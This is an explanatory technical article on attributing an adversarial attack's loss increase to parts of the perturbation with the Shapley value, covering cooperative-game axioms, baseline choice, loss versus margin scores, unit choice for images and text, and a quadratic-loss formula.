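# Attributing an adversarial attack's loss increase to parts of the perturbation with the Shapley value

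## Adversarial examples and the Shapley value

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier puts it in the wrong class. Images are the standard case. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation, and it typically shifts thousands of pixel values, each by a tiny amount. The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it together. Since 2020, researchers have applied it to adversarial perturbations by treating the components of a perturbation as players and the damage to the classifier as the total. They interpret each player's share as that component's contribution to the attack.

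### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier for K classes takes an input x, which for an image is a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one real number per class. These numbers, z₁(x) to z_K(x), are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is

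$$L(x) = -\ln p_y(x).$$

The loss is close to zero when the true class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An attack raises this loss, which the model was trained to lower.

The logit margin measures the same damage differently. Here it means the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$m(x) = \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x) - z_y(x)$$

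The margin is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the name "logit margin" only for the absolute value. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Its probability is about 0.67, the loss is 0.41 and the margin is −1. If an attack swaps the first two logits, the loss rises by 1 to 1.41 and the margin rises by 2 to +1.

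The loss and the margin also differ in shape. With only two classes, the loss is L = ln(1 + eᵐ), which is almost flat when the margin m is very negative and rises with a slope close to one when m is large. On an image that the network classifies with great confidence, the loss barely responds to small changes, so its slope gives an attack little guidance. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives this vanishing gradient as the reason why Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replaced cross-entropy with other objectives in their attacks. The margin's sign also shows whether the prediction has flipped, which the loss does not always show. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.92, while a mistaken one can have a loss as low as ln 2, or 0.69.

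### Perturbations and gradient attacks

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the clean input x, subject to a limit ε on its size. An L-infinity limit caps the absolute value of each component of δ at ε, while an L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared components, at ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

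The choice of limit affects how an attack spreads its changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. The usual L-infinity limit for these images is 8/255. A perturbation that changes every value by this much has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far above the usual L2 limit of 0.5. An L2 attack, however, can change a single value by the full 0.5.

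An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, and a targeted attack seeks a particular one. The untargeted problem is usually written as

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where p is 2 or infinity. The attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

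$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

The attack changes every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

To explain why such a crude method works, they start with a linear score w·x. Adding δ changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the change equals εan, where a is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The change therefore grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative products tend to cancel.

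If the loss were linear in the input, with weights wᵢ, component i of the perturbation would contribute exactly wᵢδᵢ to the loss increase, regardless of the other components. But a neural network's loss is not linear in its input. Changing one pixel may have little effect alone and a large effect once other pixels have changed, or the reverse, so "the contribution of pixel i" has no obvious meaning without a rule that defines it.

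Multi-step attacks follow the curvature that a single step ignores. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

The operation Π projects the result back to the nearest permitted input. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations that produced them were far apart, with angles between pairs close to 90 degrees. A division of credit describes one particular δ, and an equally damaging δ for the same image may have its effect in quite different places.

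Attacks of this kind still work. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.78% of clean images but none of those attacked at the 8/255 limit. Adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs, helps considerably. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 defended models for this setting, published from 2018 to 2024. The most robust one correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images. Accuracy figures under attack are upper bounds, because someone may find a stronger attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to norm-limited perturbations "largely unsolved".

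### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

*Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) gives the standard definition of a cooperative game as a finite set N of n players and a characteristic function v. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and v(S) is a number that measures what its members achieve without the other players. The empty coalition has a value of zero. Modeling a contest between an attacker and a defender is a different use of game theory.

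When player i joins a coalition S, the score changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the player's marginal contribution to S, and it generally depends on who is already there. The Shapley value removes the dependence by averaging. Let the players arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all n! possible orders. For a given S that does not contain i, there are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, which gives the formula

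$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. With three players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, its contributions to the two one-player coalitions have weight 1/6 each, and its contribution to the coalition of both other players has weight 1/3.

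Suppose player A achieves 10 alone, player B achieves 20 alone, and together they achieve 50. If A arrives first, A adds 10 and B adds 40. If B arrives first, B adds 20 and A adds 30. The averages are 20 for A and 30 for B. Each player gets the amount it achieves alone plus half of the extra 20 that they achieve only together.

If the pair instead achieves only 8, with everything else unchanged, the surplus is −22 and the shares become −1 for A and 9 for B. So a player who is useful alone can have a negative share because it interferes with another.

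### What the axioms settle

Why average over orders at all? Lloyd Shapley's justification was a list of conditions that a fair rule ought to meet. In the form now common in machine learning there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the score of all players together. If the empty coalition has a score other than zero, they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition without them get the same share.
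- Dummy: a player who adds the same amount v({i}) − v(∅) to every coalition gets exactly that amount. A player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the scores of two games are added to make a third, each player's share in the third is the sum of its shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four axioms, a result known as the uniqueness theorem. The proof, in outline, uses a simple game for each non-empty group T, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry requires them to split the joint effect evenly, and by efficiency each gets 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes all the shares. In the example with a joint score of 50, the weights are 10 for {A},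 20 for {B} and 20 for {A, B}, and A's share is 10 + 20/2 = 20, as before.

Shapley's own proof covered only superadditive games, as *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* notes. In these games, two coalitions with no member in common never do worse by merging. This restriction would be awkward here because changes to different pixels can easily work against each other, but the result does not depend on it. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves uniqueness by applying the axioms only to the game at hand, its subgames (the same game with some players removed), and the sums and differences of these. Linearity, perhaps the least self-evident of the four axioms, is not essential either. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the same rule from a monotonicity condition, without linearity or the dummy axiom. The condition implies that a player's share depends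 only on that player's own marginal contributions.

All of these results take v as given. They single out one division for each game but don't determine which game to use. Consider a two-class network with a margin of −4 on some image, and two changes to the image, one of which always raises the margin by 2 and the other by 4. With the margin as the score, the shares are 2 and 4, a third and two thirds of the total, and there is no surplus to split. With the cross-entropy loss as the score, the changes achieve 0.11 and 0.67 alone but 2.11 together. The shares are now 0.77 and 1.34, or 37% and 63%, and well over half of the total is surplus. Only the score differs between the two calculations, and each division is the unique correct one for its game. The results also leave open the choice of players and of what replaces an absent player.

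### From Shapley's paper to perturbations

Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to measure what a player can expect from a game. He originally used three axioms, which Sobolev reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*. Shapley's efficiency axiom already covered players who add nothing, so he needed no separate axiom for them. For decades, the value was applied mostly in economics and political science.

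The players' shares do not show whether they helped or hindered one another. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) gave an axiomatic basis for measures of interaction within any coalition, again using linearity, dummy and symmetry. For two players, the measure that corresponds to the Shapley value is the interaction index, which is the average change in one player's marginal contribution when the other is also present.

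The Shapley value became a tool for explaining model outputs in machine learning, and Scott Lundberg's 2017 work is a common reference. The players are the features of an input, such as pixels or words, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep their values. In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) describe this approach as a foundation of most feature attribution methods, but they object to the efficiency axiom when features have overlapping roles.

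Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University extended the use of the Shapley value from features to perturbations. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) treated each component of δ (a perturbation unit) as a player and used the logit margin as the score. They studied transfer, meaning how well a perturbation made on one model works against another, and proposed that perturbations transfer less well when their units interact more strongly.

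Two later papers from the group defined the game differently. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the pixels of the image as players, rather than units of the perturbation. It replaces an absent pixel with its average value over many images and compares the interactions before and after an attack. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps perturbation pixels as players in one analysis. In another, it uses image regions as players and scores a coalition by the size of the perturbation that an attack needs when it may alter only the regions in that coalition.

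Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) returned to the 2020 paper's question in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, using the increase in loss as the score. They extended the argument about transfer to cover twelve attack methods instead of five. In their experiments, they divided each perturbation into 16 × 16 regions.

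## Turning an attack into a cooperative game

Computing Shapley values for an adversarial perturbation requires choosing what an absent unit looks like, which number measures the damage, and how to divide the perturbation into units. The first choice is easy, but the other two can be made in many ways, and each unit's share of the damage depends on both.

### A score for every subset

Start from a finished attack: an image x, a classifier, and the perturbation δ that the attacker found. From here on δ stays fixed. For any coalition S of perturbation units, let δ^(S) be the partial perturbation that keeps the units in S and sets the rest to zero:

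$$\delta^{(S)}_i = \begin{cases} \delta_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

Add δ^(S) to the clean image, run the classifier once on the result, and record a score v(S). If the score is the increase in loss, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, this gives

$$v(S) = L(x + \delta^{(S)}) - L(x).$$

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.98, and the attack changed them by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.02. The classifier receives 0.23, 0.50 and 1.00 for the coalition of units 1 and 3, the clean image for the empty coalition, and the adversarial example for the full coalition. Three units make eight such images, and n units make 2ⁿ, which are the corners of a box with x at one corner and x + δ at the opposite one. The classifier has to run in a fixed state, with any random component switched off, or the same coalition could get two different scores.

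Every image in this box is one that the attacker could have submitted. Each component of δ^(S) is either δᵢ or zero, so its largest absolute value and Euclidean length cannot exceed those of δ. If δ satisfies an L-infinity or L2 limit, so does δ^(S). The pixels also stay in range, because each component of x + δ^(S) is either xᵢ or xᵢ + δᵢ, and both lie between 0 and 1. So v(S) is always the damage done by a permitted attack, though often a weak one. It can even exceed the score of the full perturbation when some units reduce the effect of others and the attacker didn't detect this.

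The perturbation δ stays fixed, and the attack is not rerun for any coalition S. An attacker who could change only the units in S would usually find a more harmful perturbation than δ^(S). Rerunning the attack for each coalition would define a different game, which measures how large a perturbation an attack needs rather than the effect of a given δ.

### The clean input as the absent state

When the players are the features of the input itself, it is difficult to represent a player's absence, because a classifier needs a value for every pixel. Ren and colleagues, in their work on adversarial robustness, replace an absent pixel with its average over many images. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and its average is 0.5, removing it changes the input by 0.4, which is almost 13 times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Most coalitions in such a game produce images that mix original pixels with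 grey ones, and it is hard to know whether the classifier's response reflects the missing pixels or the grey replacements.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to measure how bad this is. They took the weights of the simple games from the uniqueness proof, one for each group of players, and checked how these weights change when a pixel is made absent. A good absent value should remove the weight of every group containing that pixel and create no new weights. They computed a ratio that increases with the effects that survive masking and the effects that masking introduces, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.66 for zeros, 0.73 for blurring and 0.80 for average values. On MNIST average values did best of these three, at 0.30, and zeros did worst, at 1.17, so the ranking differs between datasets. Absent values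 learned for the purpose lowered the ratio to 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on MNIST.

Their smallest example shows how much the wrong absent values can distort the Shapley values. The model computes w(p − 2)(q − 3), and the input is p = 3 and q = 4. If 2 and 3 are the true absent values of p and q, the output w is a joint effect of the two variables, and each gets w/2. If both absent values are set to 1 instead, the shares become −w and 0, even though the model and the input haven't changed.

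Newer models have the same problem. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of making image tokens absent in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. (Tokens are the pieces into which such a model divides its input.) With all the image tokens absent, the model should answer as it does from the text alone. Blocking the model's attention to the absent tokens gave a divergence of 0.37 between the two answer distributions. Substituting tokens from a black or grey image still gives the model an image, and the divergence was 2.72 for black and 3.27 for grey.

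The shares may still be useful for some purposes. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combined them into one score per question, and each alternative ranked their 100 test questions in nearly the same order as attention blocking did, with rank correlations of 0.95 or higher. But the sign of the score was supposed to be meaningful, and the average score on wrongly answered questions was positive under three of the methods and negative under the other three.

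In the perturbation game, removing a player means restoring the clean value xᵢ, which removes δᵢ completely. Partly perturbed images can trigger responses that neither x nor x + δ triggers, but the attribution should include these responses because they are real effects of permitted attacks.

The construction also has a name. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define baseline Shapley for an input x, a second input x′ called the baseline, and a model f, with the score

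$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

Features in S keep their input values, and all others take their baseline values. This is the perturbation game, up to a constant that doesn't affect the shares, when the input is the adversarial image, the baseline is the clean image, and f is the loss or the margin.

Sundararajan and Najmi criticize how people cite Shapley's theorem, because it guarantees properties of v while users want properties of the model. One popular alternative to Baseline Shapley fills in absent features from their distribution in the data, given the features that are present. In one of their examples, this gives 11.25 to each of two features, although the model ignores one of them. Baseline Shapley always gives a share of zero to a feature the model ignores. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom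 and symmetry as conditions on the model, together with two more conditions. The scale on which a feature is measured must not affect the shares, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its share. For a perturbation, it follows that pixels that the classifier ignores or that the attack left alone have a share of zero, and that the shares are the same whether brightness runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

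The theorem assumes a given baseline, and in vision the choice of baseline is usually the weak point. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that a black baseline produces unrealistic mixtures of black pixels and image pixels. With the clean image as the baseline, the mixtures differ from a real photograph by at most ε per value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based work. It lists three standard options: using a single fixed reference, averaging over many references, and conditioning on the features that are present. A single reference can look arbitrary for ordinary images, but it is the only one of the three that fits the question for an attack, because any other reference would bring in differences between this picture and others.

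Playing the game over image pixels twice, once on the clean image and once on the attacked one, and subtracting the shares does not give the same attribution as the perturbation game. Ren and colleagues compare interactions in this way in their robustness paper, with the log-probability of a chosen class as the score. If that class is the true one, the differences between the two sets of shares add up to exactly the increase in loss, but they divide it differently among the pixels. For example, suppose the score is the product of two pixel values, absent pixels are black (zero), and the attack changes the image from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.8). The product rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the pixel game, each pixel's share rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so half of the increase goes to a pixel that the attack didn't change. In the perturbation game, the second pixel gets all of it.

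Replacing an absent unit with random noise of the same size, +ε or −ε with equal probability, is a defensible alternative to restoring its clean value. For a linear model, both give the same shares on average. But if a unit's effect on the loss is pure curvature, hδᵢ²/2, which is the same whether the pixel goes up or down, its contribution is hε²/2 against the clean value and zero against noise. The noise reference credits a unit only for the direction the attacker chose, while the clean reference also credits it for harm that any change of that size would have done. The clean reference matches the total to be divided, which is the loss increase over the clean image, but a high share does not prove that the attacker chose the direction well.

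### Loss, margin and target

The papers that play this game use three different scores. Zhang and colleagues use the loss increase given above. Wang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on transfer, use the logit margin of the partly attacked image, m(x + δ^(S)). Here the empty coalition has the clean image's margin as its score, usually a negative number. That does no harm, because the shares depend only on differences. Wang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on attributions, study targeted attacks and replace the highest wrong-class logit with the logit of the target class t:

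$$v(S) = z_t(x+\delta^{(S)}) - z_y(x+\delta^{(S)})$$

All three increase as the attack improves, but they are not interchangeable, as the earlier example with two changes showed for the loss and the margin. An example with three units also shows how the choice affects the interactions. In a linear model with two classes, the margin m on the clean image is again −4, and units A, B and C add 3, 2 and 1 to it, each regardless of the others. The full perturbation therefore brings the margin to +2, and the loss L = ln(1 + eᵐ) rises from 0.018 to 2.127.

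| Unit | Margin it adds | Share in the margin game | Loss increase alone | Share in the loss game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.295 | 1.008 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.725 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.376 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 0.434 | 2.109 |

In the margin game, each unit's Shapley value equals what it adds alone. In the loss game, the increases that the units produce alone sum to 0.434, about a fifth of the total, and the rest comes from their acting together. Without C, A and B raise the loss by 0.295 and 0.109 separately but by 1.295 together, a surplus of 0.891. With C present, the surplus is 1.169. The interaction index of A and B is the average of these two surpluses, 1.030, compared with zero in the margin game.

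The interaction between A and B comes from the bend in the loss curve, not from anything in the model. The first few units move the margin along the flat part of the curve, where the loss barely changes, so the next unit adds more to the loss. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, any two units that both raise the margin of a linear two-class model interact positively in the loss game, and a unit that raises the margin interacts negatively with one that lowers it. The bend is sharpest at a margin of zero, where the prediction flips. If the same example starts at a margin of +6 instead of −4, the interaction between A and B shrinks to about 0.001.

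This makes attacks harder to compare. If two attacks target the same linear model, the one that crosses the decision boundary can show much larger interactions in the loss game than the one that stops short, even though pixels combine in the same way in both. The scale of the logits also affects the loss game's proportions. Doubling every logit changes no predictions and doubles each share in the margin game, so the proportions there stay the same, but in the loss game A's portion of the total falls from 48% to 45%.

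In the example, the loss and the margin at least rank the units in the same order, but for a nonlinear network they may not. Suppose the clean margin is again −4. Unit A alone raises it to −2, and unit B alone leaves it unchanged. When a third unit C is present, adding A brings the margin to 0 and adding B brings it to 1. With three players, the difference between A's and B's shares is the average of A's lead over B without C and with C. In the margin game, A's share is therefore larger by (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. In the loss game, A's lead without C, at low margins, is only 0.11, while B's lead with C, near the boundary, is 0.62, so B's share is larger by (0.62 − 0.11)/2 ≈ 0.26.

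With three or more classes, the margin itself is nonlinear in the logits, because the wrong class with the highest logit can change from one coalition to the next. Suppose the true class has logit 4 and two wrong classes have logit 0. One unit adds 3 to the first wrong class, and another unit adds 3 to the second. Either unit alone raises the margin from −4 to −1, and both together also raise it to −1. Their shares are 1.5 each and their interaction is −3, even though the model is again linear. In the loss game the interaction is only −0.07. If the first wrong class is a fixed target, the shares are 3 and 0 and the interaction is zero.

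Of the three scores, only the difference between two fixed logits is free of interactions in every linear model, so it is the best one for studying how a network combines changes. However, it gives a coalition no credit for pushing the image into some other wrong class, which suits a targeted attack but is questionable for an untargeted one. The loss increase is the right total to divide when the goal is to find where the loss came from, but its interactions are not a property of the network alone.

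### Pixels, regions and frequencies

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, δ has 150,528 components, three for each of the 50,176 pixels. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues group the pixels into a 16 × 16 grid. This gives 256 players, each a block of 196 pixels whose perturbations are present or absent together.

A region's share need not equal the sum of the shares its pixels would get in the finer game. The grid also hides differences within a cell, including pixels whose effects oppose each other, and its lines can cut through the middle of an eye or a wheel. Some evidence suggests that coarse results can hold when the grid changes. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues recomputed their scores with three ways of grouping the image, from 12 players to about 71, and the ordering of their test questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.99. However,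 this ordering ranks whole inputs by a summary score, so its stability is a much weaker result than agreement on which part of an image matters.

An image can also be divided by frequency instead of by region. A Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture to alternation between neighbouring pixels. *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2022) uses these frequency components as players and the classifier's output for the true class as the score. It argues that zero is the natural reference for an absent component because a convolution, the basic operation in these networks, is linear in the frequency components. But a convolution is also linear in the pixels, so the argument gives no reason to prefer frequencies. The networks also contain nonlinear steps between the convolutions,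 so their output is not linear in either.

Their players are components of the image, not of the perturbation, and an empty coalition is a uniform picture with the image's average brightness. After computing the Shapley values, they transform δ to the frequency domain, keep only the part on selected frequencies, and measure the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network. The part of δ on components with positive Shapley values in the clean image caused nearly as many errors as the whole perturbation, and far more than the part on components with negative values. High frequencies caused more errors than low ones. In a game whose players are parts of δ, these error rates would be the scores of a few hand-picked coalitions. They show what some parts of δ do alone, but the Shapley value also requires the effect of adding each part to every combination of the others.

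The full game can also be played with the frequency components of δ as units. An absent component is then zero, and the empty coalition is the clean image, as before. Waves that come in pairs have to enter together, or the partial perturbation would not consist of real numbers. Every coalition still satisfies the L2 limit, because removing a wave can only shorten δ, but some coalitions can break the L-infinity limit and so are not allowed as attacks. For example, a row of four pixels may have the perturbation (ε, ε, ε, −ε). Removing the fastest wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel, leaves (0.5ε, 1.5ε, 0.5ε, −0.5ε). The second pixel is now over the limit, and if it was already bright, it may also leave the permitted range.

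A perturbation can also be divided into frequency bands or wavelets. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) groups frequencies into bands and uses the Shapley value to assign predictive power to each band, again for images rather than perturbations. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses wavelets for attribution. These are short waves that each have a position and a scale, so a component can show both where something is and how fine it is.

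The choice would matter little if all these games told one story in different coordinates, but they do not. Suppose the loss increase is the product δ₁δ₂ of two pixel changes, and the attack is δ = (2, 1). Neither change does anything alone, together they raise the loss by 2, and so each pixel gets 1 and their interaction is 2. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and use as units the part of δ that the two pixels share and the part in which they differ:

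$$s = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \delta_1\delta_2 = \frac{s^2 - d^2}{2}$$

The shared part alone raises the loss by 2.25, the differing part alone lowers it by 0.25, and together they raise it by 2. The two parts therefore have no interaction, and their shares are 2.25 and −0.25. The model, image, attack and score are the same as in the calculation with two pixels, where the shares were equal and the whole increase came from interaction.

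Whenever the loss is close to quadratic around x, all pairwise interactions vanish if the coordinates are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Whether the units of a perturbation interact strongly therefore depends on the choice of units. The invariance in Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem does not prevent this, because it covers rescaling each coordinate separately but does not cover mixing them.

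In ordinary applications, too, Shapley values depend on how features are represented. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed and grouped ages into 12 ranges before computing Shapley values. For one person, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, taking it from the most important feature to the fifth. A lender could use such grouping to make a protected characteristic look harmless.

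A unit can also be part of a feature's change. Sundararajan and Najmi describe slicing each feature's change into many small steps of equal size and treating every step as a player. For a smooth score, each feature's combined share approaches the one given by Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the three-unit example, Integrated Gradients divides the loss increase of 2.109 exactly in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so using finer steps for the same pixels moves the shares from 1.008, 0.725 and 0.376 towards 1.054, 0.703 and 0.351.

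Pixel values are a reasonable default under an L-infinity limit, because the limit applies to each value separately and turning values on and off never breaks it. An L2 limit treats all directions alike, so it gives no reason to prefer pixels. In that case, it is worth computing the shares in a second set of coordinates before drawing conclusions about how parts of the perturbation interact.

### Attacks on text

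Language models read discrete tokens, which can't be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255 the way pixel values can. How the image method carries over to text depends on the kind of edit. If the attacker replaces words with near-synonyms, each replacement is a unit, and its absent state is the original word. Every coalition then stays within the attack's cap on replaced words, just as it stays within a norm limit for images. But if the attacker changed "film is" to "films are", applying only one of the two changes creates a grammatical error that neither the original nor the attacked text contains, so the two words are better treated as one unit.

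*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) includes Shapley values for attacked text, but treats every word of the finished text as a player. For word substitutions, it tests whether an attribution method finds the words the attacker put in. This test would be trivial in a game with only the substitutions as players, because every player would be a word the attacker put in. Such a game instead measures how much each substitution contributed.

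Attacks that append text are harder to treat as a cooperative game. Some attacks on chatbots add a string of tokens after a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The empty coalition is the request alone, and the full coalition is the request with the whole string. But a string of 20 tokens has more than a million partial coalitions, and an added token replaced nothing, so there is no original token to restore when a coalition leaves it out.

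A filler token is a poor solution for most models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned by filling in masked tokens, so its mask token does stand for missing information. Models that write text one token at a time get no such training, and zeros or padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to them. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead leave the token in place and block the model's attention to it. The remaining option is deletion, which can change the meaning of the remaining text. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which changes the age to 0. It avoids this by dropping the whole entry, name and value together, but an adversarial string often has no entries to drop.

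In the image game, every coalition is an attack that someone could carry out, which suggests a way to choose between deletion and blocked attention. Deletion keeps this property because a user could still type the shortened string, whereas blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, which users don't have. However, deleting a token also moves all the later ones forward, so its marginal contribution includes the effect of that shift. Blocking attention avoids this. The choice of method can also affect whether repeated tokens get equal shares. If the same token appears twice in a row, deleting either copy leaves the same text, so symmetry requires their shares to be equal. With blocked attention, the copies keep their separate positions and their shares can differ.

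## What a unit's Shapley value says about the attack

Once the units and the score are chosen, each unit has exactly one Shapley value, but this value is an average over so many coalitions that it is hard to interpret. If the loss is quadratic near the clean image, the average reduces to a short formula that is much easier to interpret.

### The formula for a quadratic loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image and H its Hessian. For a small perturbation, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the score of a coalition S by

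$$v(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} \delta_i H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

Wang and colleagues use this expansion in their 2020 paper to approximate interactions, and it gives the shares just as easily. The terms gᵢδᵢ and Hᵢᵢδᵢ²/2 involve unit i alone. They enter the score whenever i is in the coalition, regardless of the other members, so the dummy axiom assigns them to i in full. The term Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ enters only when i and j are both present, and symmetry gives each of them half. By linearity, the pieces add up to

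$$\phi_i = g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j = \delta_i\left[g_i + \frac{1}{2}(H\delta)_i\right].$$

Here (Hδ)ᵢ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδⱼ over all units j. It is how much the slope at pixel i changes between the clean and the attacked image, so a unit's share is the perturbation to that unit times the slope halfway along the attack.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove the general result that the Shapley value gives a unit every Taylor term that involves only that unit, plus an equal part of each term it shares with other units. The split doesn't depend on the powers in a term, so x₁³x₂ is divided equally between x₁ and x₂ even though x₁ is cubed.

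The formula is also the average of two simpler measures, in two different ways. The gradient at the attacked image is g + Hδ, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[\delta_i\,\nabla_i L(x) + \delta_i\,\nabla_i L(x+\delta)\Bigr],$$

which is the mean of gradient times perturbation at the clean and at the attacked input. It is also the mean of what unit i adds when it enters first and what the attack loses when unit i leaves the full perturbation. Entering first, the unit gets none of its joint effects with other units. Leaving last, it takes all of them away. The mean counts half.

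These versions agree only if the loss is quadratic. In the earlier linear model with two classes, three units added 3, 2 and 1 to a margin of −4, and the loss rose by 2.11. The expansion at the clean image predicts a rise of only 0.43, because the loss curve is nearly flat there. Averaging the two gradients gives shares that add up to 2.70, and averaging each unit's effect when added first and when added last gives shares that add up to 2.25. All three methods are exact in the margin game, because this model's margin is linear. The formula is a poor way to compute shares of the loss when an attack pushes a confident prediction across the decision boundary, although it still shows what the shares are made of.

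A second problem is that many image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their logits are piecewise linear in the input. The second derivatives of these logits are zero wherever they exist. A logit difference can therefore have a Hessian of zero at x even though its slope changes hundreds of times between x and x + δ. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply to these networks and suggest using a smooth substitute for ReLU to gain insight. For these networks, it is better to read (Hδ)ᵢ as the actual change in slope between the two images.

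Averaging the gradients at the two ends is the simplest trapezoidal approximation to Integrated Gradients. For a quadratic loss, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give identical shares. They first differ at third order, where Integrated Gradients splits a term in proportion to each variable's power, so x₁²x₂ goes two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂.

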